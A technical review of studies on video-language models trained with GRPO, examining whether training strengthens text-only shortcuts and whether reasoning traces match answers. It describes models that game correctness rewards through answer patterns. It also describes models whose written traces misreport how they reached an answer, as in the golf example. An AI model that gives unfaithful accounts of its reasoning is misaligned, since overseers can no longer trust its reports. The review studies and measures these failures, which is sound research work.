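The paper's headline gain of "up to 6.2 points" is the difference in average score at 64 frames between the model trained on the filtered set (59.5) and the model trained on the full set (53.3). Two thirds of it comes from MMVU, where the full-set model scores 12.4 points lower. The filtered-set model averages 2.3 points above the base model. On the benchmark questions that GPT-5-mini couldn't answer without the video, the filtered-set model scores 5.0 points above the full-set model and 1.6 above the base model.

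The filtered model's average rises steadily with more frames, gaining 2.7 points between 16 and 64. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that it makes better use of the video, but the base model gains almost as much, 2.6 points, over the same range.

The VidGround paper also emphasises that its method needs only 69.1% of the data. But with the listed settings of eight processors handling one question each per step, 700 steps would cover at most 5,600 questions, or about 3% of the filtered set. If so, filtering changed the mix of questions the model saw but did not reduce the amount of training.

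### Were the two runs matched?

The full-data model is Video-R1, as Zhang and colleagues note. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned it on 165,000 written traces before running 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. VidGround skips the fine-tuning and runs 700 steps of reinforcement learning, so the two models differ in starting point and length of training as well as in data.

The fine-tuning may explain much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B-SFT, the name Feng and colleagues gave to Video-R1 before its reinforcement learning. At 16 frames it scored 51.3% on MMVU, compared with 60.5% for the base model. If it is the same model, the drop came before reinforcement learning on the full dataset, which then raised the score to 54.5% at 16 frames but lowered it from 55.4% to 53.2% at 64 frames.

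Feng and colleagues also got much higher scores when they tested Video-R1 themselves. Their averages over the same three benchmarks were 57.1%, 58.5% and 59.2% at 16, 32 and 64 frames, almost the same as VidGround's 56.8%, 58.5% and 59.5%. But the two groups' base models also scored differently, which suggests that their tests differ, so it's safer to compare each trained model with the base model in the same paper. Feng and colleagues trained one version on the full dataset without the initial fine-tuning, which makes it the closest available match for VidGround. At 16 frames, that version gained 2.3 points over its base model, and VidGround gained 2.2.

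The fairest comparison in the VidGround paper is between the original filter and two others that also took account of the answers Qwen and Gemini gave without the video. These two filters kept 160,837 and 147,850 questions. At 32 frames, the models trained on those questions averaged 58.9% and 58.2%, against 58.5% for the original filter, so removing up to 34,000 more questions made little difference.

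A direct test of the filter would train three models from the same starting point for the same number of steps: one on the questions the filter keeps, one on all questions, and one on a random subset as large as the filtered set. Brown and colleagues used a similar random control when they pruned the VSI-Bench benchmark. On the full benchmark, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.4 points higher with the video than without it. The gap grew to 16.7 points when they removed the 54% of questions that their filters flagged, but stayed at 12.4 on average when they removed 54% at random.

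Zhang and colleagues also compared traces and found that those from VidGround refer to the video more often. One of them starts from what the video "is likely discussing", which sounds more like an inference from the question than an observation of the video.

### Shortcuts that form after filtering

The scores above don't show whether a model trained on filtered questions learns new ways to answer them without the video. In November 2026, Shin and colleagues found that it can, although they studied supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. They used Something-Something v2, a set of short clips with labels such as "Pushing [something] from left to right". For each clip, they made a multiple-choice question from its label and similar ones, such as the same push in the other direction. They then filtered out questions that could be answered without the video, which removed about 10%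 of the items and left 56,922 for training.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested it with and without video. The tests used filtered questions from the same collection and from Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and freely written options. The table also includes their remedy, VETO.

| Model | Something-Something, with video | Something-Something, blind | Perception Test, with video | Perception Test, blind |
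|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 49.1% | 19.3% | 61.1% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.6% | 49.8% | 61.1% | 38.3% |
| VETO | 89.2% | 25.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

The base model scores below chance when tested blind (without the video) because the filter removed the questions it got right that way. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model could answer half of the Something-Something questions blind. On Perception Test, its blind accuracy rose by 17 points while its accuracy with the video stayed the same. The shortcut appeared in the first epoch and with as few as 1,000 training items. Blind accuracy rose by at least 20 points in all seven models tested, which ranged from about 2 to 32 billion parameters.

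A blind filter finds only the questions a model can already answer from the text, so it can miss those the model could learn to answer that way. Brown and colleagues measured this difference by training a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on part of each benchmark and testing it on the rest. Before training, the model scored close to 25% on both MMStar, an image benchmark, and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Training added 4.1 points on VideoMME and 5.4 on MMStar, but 13.6 on VSI-Bench, where questions generated from templates have predictable answers.

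Shin and colleagues don't identify the regularity their models learned, but their question design suggests a likely one. Eight of the sixteen groups of labels have only two members, so they added two distractors that are never the right answer in that group. A model that learned to eliminate these distractors and otherwise guessed would score about 36% without the video, compared with 25.7% for random choice. This can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on datasets with freely written options also raised accuracy without the video, by 8.1 points for NExT-QA and 11.6 points for STAR. Both datasets supplied videos for Video-R1.

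### How VETO restricts the update

VETO limits what fine-tuning can change. Shin and colleagues first run 400 questions without video through the base model and record the vectors that enter each layer. With these $n$ vectors as the columns of a matrix $H$, they compute

$$C = \frac{1}{n} H H^\top$$

The leading eigenvectors of $C$ are the directions in which text-only inputs are strongest. They keep enough of them to account for 95% of the total, on average about 250 out of 3,584, as the columns of a matrix $U$. After every training step they replace the change to the layer's weights, $\Delta W$, with

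$$\Delta W\,(I - UU^\top)$$

For an input that lies entirely in the text directions, this product is zero, so the layer gives the same output as before fine-tuning. The model keeps what it could already infer from text and learns mainly from the directions that the video adds. The restriction also prevents the model from learning new, legitimate uses of the text.

Blocking the same number of random directions left blind accuracy at 49.6%, so the choice of directions matters. Shuffling the options in every epoch also hardly helped, leaving blind accuracy at 49.4%. VETO scored 1.5 to 3.4 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on five other benchmarks and took about 6% more computing time. On NExT-QA and STAR, it limited the rise in blind accuracy to 1.3 points, while accuracy on the full input stayed nearly the same.

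Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards the correct letter on every question. GRPO reinforces only answers the model samples, so the model might learn the shortcut more slowly. But GRPO could still reinforce a pattern in the options when the model guesses correctly by luck, even on questions that passed a blind filter.

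## Three experiments on whether training strengthens shortcuts

Shin and colleagues showed that supervised fine-tuning can give a model a shortcut it didn't have before. Three studies from 2026 tested models before and after GRPO training, or at checkpoints during it, to see whether GRPO has a similar effect. In the first study, the model has to watch the video to use the shortcut, so a blind test would miss it.

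### A shortcut that needs the video

*Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used CLEVRER, a collection of computer-generated clips of colliding objects. Some of Video-R1's training data also came from CLEVRER. CLEVRER's counterfactual questions ask what would happen if one of the objects were missing.

In one clip, a green rubber cube stops a yellow cylinder from hitting a green metal sphere, and the question asks what would happen without the cube. One option is that the cylinder and the metal sphere collide. Wu and colleagues call this option inferential because the collision never happens in the clip, so the model has to work out where the cylinder would go if the cube weren't there. Another option, which they call observational, is that a purple sphere hits the metal sphere. The model can reject this option without considering the cube, because the two spheres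 never touch in the clip. The shortcut is to judge the options by what happened in the clip instead of what would have happened without the cube. A blind filter such as VidGround would keep these questions unless the answer could also be guessed from the text alone.

CLEVRER comes with a log of every collision, so a program can sort the options by searching the log for the event each one describes. It labels an option observational if it finds the event and inferential if it doesn't. The labels are rougher than the example suggests. The log contains no collision between the purple sphere and the metal sphere, so the published rule would label that option inferential.

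This method classified 13,674 of the 18,473 counterfactual training questions, or 74.0%, as observational. (An appendix gives 12,191, or 66%, for what seems to be the same set.) If the shortcut is right on all of these and wrong on the rest, it earns an average correctness reward of 0.74, and a model that tries to reason about the missing object must be right more than 74% of the time to earn more.

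Wu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on 1,000 questions of both kinds. They then scored its judgments of individual options, 11,524 observational and 1,224 inferential. Accuracy on the inferential options fell from 73.9% to 63.1%, while accuracy on the observational ones held steady or rose. The 7-billion-parameter model was more robust. With 1,224 options, chance variation in the test sample could explain a difference of three or four points, but not eleven. Chance variation from a single training run is harder to rule out.

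The usual score, accuracy on whole counterfactual questions with one right answer, was 44.7% for the base model and 64.9% for a model trained with GRPO on 1,000 questions. Only about one test option in ten is inferential, so the large drop in accuracy on those options barely affects this score.

### Pushing the model away from a biased copy

The remedy, VideoThinker, begins by deliberately making the problem worse in a copy of the 3B model. Wu and colleagues took 500 observational questions and deleted the condition from each, so that "Which event will happen if the cylinder is removed?" became "Which event will happen?" They trained the copy on these questions until it reliably described the clip as filmed.

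They then froze this biased copy and trained a fresh model on 1,000 ordinary counterfactual questions. In GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, VideoThinker puts the biased copy in the reference model's place and reverses the sign, so that the model gains by moving away from it:

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{reward}}(\theta) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{bias}})$$

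Here $J_{\text{reward}}$ is the usual GRPO objective without its penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' next-token probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the push. The results, in per cent, include several variants that test the explanation:

| Training of the 3B model | CLEVRER, counterfactual | MMVU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.9 | 52.0 |
| Pushed away from the biased copy | 79.1 | 56.8 |
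| Pulled towards the biased copy | 74.3 | 52.6 |
| Pushed away from VideoRFT-3B, another video model | 75.4 | 53.1 |
| Pushed away from the base model | 63.3 | 53.3 |

Pushing the model away from the biased copy raised its CLEVRER score by 14.2 points, but pulling it towards the copy also raised the score, by 9.4 points. Most of the CLEVRER gain therefore can't come from unlearning the shortcut. Most CLEVRER options are observational, so a model that describes clips well should do better on them regardless of what it has learned about missing objects. MMVU, which uses other videos, is better evidence for the remedy, because only pushing the model away from the biased copy helped much there.

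The push also applies to every token, including the names of objects and the sensible parts of what the biased copy writes about physics. With $\beta$ at 0.1 instead of 0.01, the CLEVRER score dropped to 62.2%, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model unlearning useful knowledge about collisions. The MMVU score rose slightly, to 58.4%.

Some of VideoThinker's other gains look too large for that explanation. On TempCompass, the base model scored 30.0%, ordinary GRPO 41.4% and VideoThinker 63.5%. A thousand questions about colliding shapes are unlikely to have taught the model that much about general video, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format.

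### No collapse under LoRA

In November 2026, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, reported that ordinary GRPO improved the same 3B model on every type of CLEVRER question. Their main subject is a test that blacks out the regions a model cites, but they also trained without citations, rewarding only the answer and the format. They tried one training mix with equal numbers of the four question types and another in CLEVRER's own proportions, 72% of which are descriptive questions about what is visible. They also tested the released VideoThinker model. All figures are percentages, except the last row, which is in percentage points:

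| CLEVRER questions | Base | GRPO, equal mix | GRPO, CLEVRER's mix | VideoThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 72.0 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 74.8 |
| Explanatory | 70.2 | 93.9 | 95.7 | 82.4 |
| Predictive | 76.4 | 90.0 | 86.8 | 83.6 |
| Counterfactual | 71.2 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy lost when every frame is black | 28 | 47 | 50 | 49 |

Unlike Wu and colleagues, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. This may limit how much training can overwrite the model's existing abilities. Their 1,500 training questions covered all four types, whereas Wu and colleagues used only counterfactual ones. They also used a different prompt and initialisation, and a learning rate ten times higher. They list their penalty for drifting from the base model as another difference, although the earlier experiment used one of similar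 strength (0.05, against 0.04 here). They didn't test which difference mattered, and they call the result a non-replication rather than a refutation.

The two studies also measured different things. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy report accuracy on counterfactual questions as a whole, which also rose in the first study. If one option in ten is inferential, a loss of 10.8 points on those options lowers the total by about one point, and a gain of 11 points on the others would more than offset it. The last row of the table shows that the trained models depend more on the video, but that doesn't settle the matter, because so does a model that describes the clip and ignores the missing object.

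Both models trained on CLEVRER scored lower than the base model on CausalVQA, a benchmark of causal questions about real videos. On 200 sets of answer choices, the base model scored 58.0%, the GRPO model 51.5% and VideoThinker 47.5%.

### Ordered, shuffled and missing frames

In October 2026, Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video–Language Models About Time?*, asked more directly what GRPO adds. They trained four models on CLEVRER questions for 1,200 steps, also with LoRA. They then tested each on 105 counterfactual questions with one right option out of four. Each model answered with eight frames in order, with the same frames shuffled, and blind. The scores before and after training, in per cent, were:

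| Model | Ordered | Shuffled | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.1 → 41.9 | 40.0 → 42.9 | 17.1 → 27.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 16.2 → 35.2 | 20.0 → 22.9 | 4.8 → 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.7 → 63.8 | 67.6 → 66.7 | 16.2 → 31.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.6 → 30.5 | 10.5 → 30.5 | 18.1 → 23.8 |

For the 8B model, accuracy with ordered frames rose by 4.8 points (95% interval −5.6 to 15.1), so the true change could be zero or negative. Blind accuracy, measured without the video, rose by 10.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 20.6). Training appears to have improved the model's accuracy more without the video than with it.

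This reading is complicated by the 8B model's starting score of 17.1%, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing. A model that guessed on 69% of the questions and gave no usable letter on the rest would score the same. Training could then have raised its blind accuracy to about 25% just by teaching it to always give a letter. Sadhu and Cooper name formatting as a possible cause, along with answer habits and inference from the text, but they have no record of how many answers their program could read. Another of their runs shows how much a score can depend on whether the answers are readable. After training on tasks such as putting frames back in order, the 4B model scored 50.5% with ordered frames but got none of the 105 questions right without frames, a result that random guessing would almost never produce.

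The training data may also have contained a shortcut. Many CLEVRER questions have more than one right option, and the program that prepared the data kept only the last right letter as the key. In the full set of 300 test questions prepared this way, the key was D 52% of the time. If the training questions were similar, GRPO rewarded D about twice as often as chance would suggest and marked some correct answers wrong. Always answering D on the 105 clean questions would score 26.7%, close to the 8B model's blind score after training. Sadhu and Cooper didn't keep the letters the models chose, so nobody can check whether the models learned to favor D. Always answering C on the same questions would score 31.4%, and no model in the table beat that score when tested blind after training.

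Frame order mattered little. Across all the models, training recipes and benchmarks, 38 of 41 intervals for the advantage of ordered over shuffled frames included zero. The 4B model was an exception and gained an advantage of 12.4 points on CLEVRER. Shuffling is a weak test here because the objects' positions can be enough to reconstruct the order of events.

The 8B model did much worse on real videos after this training. Its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 44.0% on NExT-QA questions about time and from 62.1% to 36.9% on part of MVBench. When the training set also included real-video questions from NExT-QA, its accuracy was 69.7% and 59.8%. But the 4B model improved on both.

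Sadhu and Cooper then ran a cleaner experiment with Qwen3-VL-8B. They used only questions with one right option and trained three models with supervised fine-tuning and three with GRPO, for 1,200 updates each. The base model scored 60.7% on the new questions, up from 37.1% earlier. Part of the difference may be due to the questions, but it adds to the suspicion that the first setup lowered the model's score for reasons unrelated to physics. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy to 71.3% and GRPO raised it to 67.4%. The 3.9-point gap has a 97.5% interval from 0.5 to 7.4. Formatting doesn't explain the gap, because the program could read every answer.

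On real videos, formatting explains nearly all of the difference. GRPO scored 7.9 points lower than fine-tuning on NExT-QA and 4.1 points lower on MVBench, but the program could read only 90% and 95% of its answers, compared with almost all of the answers from the fine-tuned models. On questions where both gave readable answers, the differences were +0.8 and −0.6 points, and both intervals included zero. The experiment's main comparisons concern accuracy and frame order, so they don't show which method makes a model more likely to answer from the text.

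### Replacing the evidence

Liang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Amplification in Video RLVR*, tested whether a model keeps giving the expected answer after the evidence for it is removed. They replaced the key parts of each video with generated clips that fit the topic but don't support the answer. They kept the question and options and added "None of the above", which became the correct answer. In the missile video, for example, a clip of a climbing missile with no pop-up might replace the frames that show the YouTube pop-up. A model that still answers A is relying on what seems plausible from the text.

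In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-VL with GRPO on 20,000 questions from Video-R1's dataset and tested it at intervals. They measured how often it chose the correct answer on the original videos, and how often it chose that same answer on altered videos for which it was no longer correct. The gap between the two rates narrowed during training, meaning the model increasingly gave the original answer whether or not the video supported it.

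Another possible reason is that the training questions nearly always had a right answer among the listed options. GRPO would then also teach the model to avoid "None of the above", even if it had seen that the pop-up was missing.

To look for the cause, Liang and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty as entropy. If the model gives each possible next token $w$ a probability $p(w)$, the entropy is

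$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$$

It is zero when the model is certain and highest when every token is equally likely. They fed the 8B model the correct response one token at a time, once with the video and once without, and averaged the entropy over the tokens. The entropy gap is the difference:

$$G = H_{\text{text}} - H_{\text{video}}$$

A large gap means the video makes the model much more certain. During GRPO, the entropy with the video fell steadily and the gap shrank, so the entropy without the video must have fallen even more. Liang and colleagues call this perceptual uncertainty collapse and conclude that a smaller proportion of the model's confidence comes from the video.

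The gap alone doesn't support a claim about proportions. Take a model choosing one of four letters, with these invented probabilities for its favourite letter and the rest split equally:

| | Favourite, text only | Favourite, with video | Entropy, text only | Entropy, with video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 70% | 2.00 bits | 1.36 bits | 0.64 bits |
| After training | 80% | 90% | 1.04 bits | 0.63 bits | 0.41 bits |

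The gap shrinks by a third, but the share of text-only uncertainty that the video removes rises from 32% before training to 40% after it. When a model becomes more certain about everything, there is less uncertainty left for the video to remove. The change in the first column is more informative, because it shows that the model has become confident without seeing the video. Entropy doesn't show whether that confidence is in the right answer.

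Liang and colleagues also estimated how much a small update towards the correct token would lower the model's entropy with and without the video. The extra reduction with the video shrank during training, so GRPO was increasingly sharpening predictions that the model could make from the text alone. This measure also shrinks when a model is already nearly certain, so it has some of the same weakness.

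### Reweighting tokens and training on altered videos

Liang and colleagues propose a method called BSPO, which uses two scores to vary the advantage from token to token within a rollout.

The first score measures how much the model's prediction of a token changes when 20% of the frames are shuffled. A high score suggests the token depends on the video. The second score measures how much the prediction changes when the prompt includes a short piece of advice written by the model itself. The model writes this advice, such as what to check in the clip, after comparing its right and wrong rollouts on the question, and does not name the correct option. A low score means the token already fits the advice.

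After standardising both scores within each rollout, BSPO multiplies the token's advantage by

$$w = 1 + 0.5\tanh\big(s\,(d_{\text{video}} - d_{\text{advice}})\big)$$

where $s$ is +1 for a rollout with a positive advantage and −1 for one with a negative advantage, and $w$ can't go below 0.8 or above 1.2. With six right rollouts out of eight, each token in a right one would normally get +0.58. Under BSPO it gets between +0.46 and +0.70, and it reaches one of these limits once the two scores differ by about 0.42. Unlike Video-R1's bonus for ordered frames, these weights don't cancel out, because they differ between tokens and apply after the advantage has been computed.

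The weights never change the sign of the advantage, so training still reinforces a correct answer reached by a shortcut. The weights are also standardised within each rollout, so a trace that ignores the video throughout gets about the same average weight as one that depends on it throughout, although the method ought to discourage the first.

On Qwen3-VL-8B, with 64 frames and averaged over three runs, the scores in per cent were:

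| Method | VideoMME | LVBench | TempCompass | MVBench | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.7 | 40.2 | 75.0 | 65.3 | 72.1 | 69.7 |
| GRPO | 65.4 | 40.8 | 75.8 | 66.0 | 74.8 | 70.2 |
| BSPO | 68.2 | 44.2 | 78.7 | 69.9 | 78.1 | 73.3 |
| BSPO without the advice score | 65.7 | 43.8 | 77.2 | 67.2 | 76.0 | 70.2 |
| BSPO without the video score | 65.9 | 43.5 | 76.1 | 66.5 | 77.2 | 71.0 |

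BSPO beat GRPO by 2.8 to 3.9 points here and by 4.1 to 7.5 points on the 4B model. Removing either score lowered accuracy by about two points on average, so the advice, which has no direct connection with shortcuts, contributes about as much to the accuracy gain as the video score. Cropping or blanking frames instead of shuffling them changed the results by at most 0.8 points.

The tests with altered videos are better evidence that BSPO affects shortcuts. As training progressed, the model improved on the original videos and chose the old answer less often on the altered ones. The entropy gap grew because the entropy without the video stayed fairly stable. BSPO and GRPO used the same training questions, which counts against the idea that a learned reluctance to choose "None of the above" explains the whole GRPO result.

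*Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach, training on altered videos as well as testing on them. Its method, CRPO, flips a clip left to right or plays it backwards, then rewards the model for changing its answer if the alteration affects what the question is about, and for keeping it if not. CRPO also adds "None of the above" to the options during training, in case the new right answer isn't among them. The test used pairs of similar videos with different answers, and a pair counted only if the model answered both correctly. The 8B Qwen3-VL scored 50.4% before training, 52.4% after GRPO and 58.1% after CRPO. The 4B model scored 45.4%, 48.2% and 54.8%. Ordinary GRPO therefore made both models slightly better at noticing a change in the video, although its correctness reward doesn't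 specifically encourage this.

### Training as a cause

None of the three studies compared ordinary training with the same training without the visual evidence. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for still images in *Same Reward, Different Skills*. They trained the 3B Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on geometry problems, once with the real diagrams and once with a plain grey image in place of each diagram. Averaged over three runs and tested with the real diagrams, the normally trained model gained 23.8 points and the one trained on grey images gained 12.5. At 7B, training on grey images recovered 78% of the normal gain. Neither 3B model gained more than four points when tested without the images. A model can therefore get much of its improvement from training without images and still need the image to answer. The same could be true of the CLEVRER models that came to depend more on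 the video in Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy's tests.

*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) gives the clearest picture of the timing for video. Xu tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 640 questions about the order of events, with the frames in order and shuffled. Early in GRPO training, about 75% to 78% of the model's answers stayed the same after shuffling. In both runs, the figure jumped to about 91% between roughly steps 16 and 24. An unchanged answer isn't necessarily a shortcut, since some questions may be answerable from a single frame, and a model that recognises more in each frame would also change its answers less often.

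Xu reduced the figure to 67% by subtracting 1 from the reward whenever a right answer survived shuffling, but accuracy fell from 82% to 61%. He attributes the drop to losing accuracy that the shortcut had inflated. A simpler explanation is that the penalty favors wrong answers on any question that doesn't depend on frame order, because a right answer that survives shuffling earns 0 while a wrong answer in the correct format earns 0.1. Applying the penalty before the jump worked better than applying it afterwards, which suggests that the shortcut is easier to prevent than to undo.

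Model size doesn't neatly explain the pattern. Wu and colleagues found the loss in a 3B model and attribute it to small models' weaker abilities, but Liang and colleagues saw changes at 8B, as did Xu. Ye and colleagues found that the larger model gained proportionally more from training without images. LoRA could have protected the models in the CLEVRER study that found no collapse, but it didn't prevent the 8B model's large losses on real videos in Sadhu and Cooper's experiment. To find out whether LoRA matters, someone would have to repeat the 3B experiment with and without it, using the same questions over several runs, and score the inferential options separately.

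The training questions are the most likely deciding factor. Ye and colleagues also used ordinary GRPO on coordinate plots with questions such as "What is the x-coordinate of the lowest point?" They made pairs of plots with the same question and, in most cases, different answers, so the text alone gave almost no clue to the answer. The 7B model's accuracy on new, more crowded plots rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. After 30 steps it had reached 74.0%, while versions trained on grey images had gained almost nothing. The reward still checked only the final answer and its format, but the model could rarely answer these questions correctly without finding the point.

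## GRPO-CARE: rewarding traces that make the right answer likely

Better training questions can make a right answer hard to reach without the video, but they don't make the trace agree with the answer. *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, June 2025) reported that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO wrote traces that supported its own answers only 57.9% of the time. The method keeps the correctness reward and adds a bonus for some of the right answers. A second copy of the model receives each trace, and a right answer earns the bonus if that copy, given the trace, assigns it a relatively high probability.

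### SEED-Bench-R1

The experiments use SEED-Bench-R1, a set of multiple-choice questions about first-person videos of everyday tasks. The model gets a clip of someone partway through a task, a final frame showing the current scene, and the goal, such as cleaning a sink. It chooses the next action, for example picking up a cloth, wringing it, rinsing it or closing the tap. The correct answer is what the person did next in the uncut video.

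The questions come from two earlier benchmarks, *EgoPlan-Bench* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2023) and *EgoPlan-Bench2* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Each question's three distractors are other actions from the same task in the same video. In *EgoPlan-Bench*, a task with ten actions yields ten questions, and each action is the correct answer once and a distractor three times on average. A model that reads only the text therefore gains little by learning which actions sound right, except for actions the person repeats. This avoids the weakness in Shin and colleagues' questions, some of which had distractors that were never right. Models tested on *EgoPlan-Bench* still tended to pick the option closest in meaning to the goal, but all but two of the 28 scored between 26% and 32%, barely above chance.

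The final frame can be another shortcut, because a hand reaching for the tap, for example, gives away the next action. The *EgoPlan-Bench* clips stop half a second before that action starts. Qiu and colleagues also rejected any final frame from which an image model could name the next action, and removed questions that GPT-4 could answer from the text alone.

| Set | Questions | Setting |
|---|---|---|
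| Training | 50,269 | Home kitchens |
| Level 1 | 2,432 | Same video collection as training |
| Level 2 | 923 | Kitchens from another collection |
| Level 3 | 1,321 | New places and tasks, including work, hobbies and recreation |

Human annotators checked the three test levels but not the training questions, so some training questions may have more than one reasonable answer.

### More right answers, mismatched traces

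In a pilot study, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,000 of the questions, with 16 frames per clip plus the final frame. They compared GRPO, with eight rollouts per question, with supervised fine-tuning on traces written by the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.4 | 40.1 | 31.3 |
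| Supervised fine-tuning | 46.2 | 46.3 | 42.7 |
| GRPO | 52.3 | 53.2 | 46.7 |

GPT-4.1 judged consistency from the question, trace and answer, without seeing the video. It scored a response 1 if the trace supported the answer and 0 if it didn't, whether or not the answer was right. In one response that scored 0, the cutting board is already on the drying rack in the trace, but the model's answer is to put it there.

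The 57.9% rate doesn't show that GRPO made consistency worse, because Chen and colleagues give no rate for the base model or the fine-tuned one. Other studies, including Video-R2, measure agreement differently, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

One example of a mismatch comes from a Level 3 question about golf. The options are (A) move the ball to the tee, (B) put the club in the cart bag, (C) hit the ball with the club and (D) move towards the golf balls. The final frame shows a ball on the tee, and the correct answer is C.

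| Model | What the trace concludes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The ball dispenser is full, so the person should go to it | D |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The person has hit a ball and should fetch another | D |
| GRPO | The person should put a ball on the tee | C |
| GRPO-CARE | The ball is on the tee and the person is ready to hit | C |

The first two traces support their wrong answers, and the second describes a shot that never happened. The GRPO trace supports A, but the model answers C, which is correct, so it receives the full correctness reward. Chen and colleagues' attention maps suggest that this model was using the part of the frame with the ball on the tee, which its trace doesn't mention. If so, the answer depended on the video, but the trace did not accurately describe how the model reached it.

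Chen and colleagues blame the mismatch on two features of ordinary GRPO. The reward depends only on the answer, and the KL penalty, which discourages drift from a reference model, applies to every token. Because a trace has far more tokens than an answer, most of the penalty falls on changes to the trace. A model can then learn to pick C while still writing much the same trace as before.

Chen, Ge and colleagues had seen similar mismatches in March with the older Qwen2-VL-7B (*Exploring the Effect of Reinforcement Learning on Video Understanding*, 2025), and they suggested a third cause. When several actions are reasonable but only one is marked correct, a model that reasons well to another gets no reward. Training on such questions could teach it to disregard its own reasoning. Testing this would require training on questions that people had checked.

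### How the bonus works

For each question, GRPO-CARE does the following:

1. The model writes eight rollouts, and a program scores their answers and layout.
2. The program keeps the rollouts with the right answer.
3. It feeds the question, the video and each kept trace to the second copy, known as the reference model. With $x$ for the question and video, $\tau$ for the trace and $a_1,\dots,a_n$ for the tokens of the answer, it computes the average probability of those tokens:

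$$p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\phi(a_i \mid x, \tau, a_{<i})$$

4. It lowers any value of $p$ above 0.95 to 0.95.
5. It averages the capped values and subtracts 0.01. Every right rollout at or above this threshold earns a bonus of 0.5.
6. It computes the advantages from the new rewards and updates the model without a KL penalty.

After every ten steps, the reference model's weights $\phi$ move slightly towards the weights $\theta$ of the model in training:

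$$\phi \leftarrow 0.995\,\phi + 0.005\,\theta$$

If each step covers four questions, as the batch size suggests, 6,000 questions take 1,500 steps, after which the original weights still make up about 47% of the reference model.

Suppose six of eight rollouts are right, with capped likelihoods of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40. The threshold is about 0.78, so the first four earn the bonus. Leaving out the layout reward, the mean reward is 1 and the standard deviation about 0.61:

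| Rollout | Reward | Advantage | Advantage in ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with bonus | 1.5 | +0.82 | +0.58 |
| Right, without bonus | 1 | 0 | +0.58 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.63 | −1.73 |

In this group, training no longer reinforces a right answer whose trace supports a different answer. If all eight answers are right, GRPO-CARE can still reward some traces more than others, much as Video-R1's length bonus favours some response lengths.

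The bonus has no effect when only one rollout in the group is correct. That rollout alone determines the average, so it always gets the bonus, and a lucky guess still gets an advantage of +2.65, however poor its trace.

The cap keeps training from rewarding tiny differences in likelihood. Once every right trace gives a likelihood above 0.95, all of them earn the bonus and it cancels out. Wrong answers earn no bonus because a trace can support a wrong answer, as the fine-tuned model's golf trace does. Son, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, also found a benefit from excluding wrong answers, using a different bonus. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter text model on mathematics and rewarded traces that resembled the others in their group. Average accuracy was 55.5% when only right answers could earn the bonus and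 51.9% when all answers could.

### How much the bonus adds

GRPO-CARE raised Level 3 accuracy from 46.7% to 53.4% and consistency by 24.5 points. But it changes two things at once, adding the bonus and dropping the KL penalty. Chen and colleagues tested them separately, along with other penalties and bonuses. All figures are percentages:

| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
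| Ordinary GRPO | 52.3 | 53.2 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| KL penalty against the slowly updated copy | 54.7 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 60.0 |
| The same, for high-accuracy rollouts only | 55.1 | 53.8 | 49.2 | 61.7 |
| The same, with separate penalties for trace and answer | 54.8 | 54.9 | 47.5 | 76.8 |
| No KL penalty and no bonus | 55.4 | 54.4 | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| Bonus proportional to the likelihood | 56.6 | 55.5 | 50.6 | 80.3 |
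| Bonus if the copy, given the trace, also answers correctly | 55.2 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 86.4 |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 82.4 |

Removing the KL penalty accounted for 4.6 of the 6.7 points gained on Level 3 and about half of the gain in consistency. The bonus added the other 2.1 points of accuracy and 12.4 points of consistency. Using separate penalties for trace and answer also raised consistency, from 61.7% to 76.8%, which supports the idea that the ordinary penalty penalizes the trace too heavily.

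Higher consistency doesn't always bring higher accuracy. The most consistent model, trained with a bonus for answers that the copy could reproduce, was less accurate on every level than the model trained with no bonus. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the randomness of sampling a new answer from the copy.

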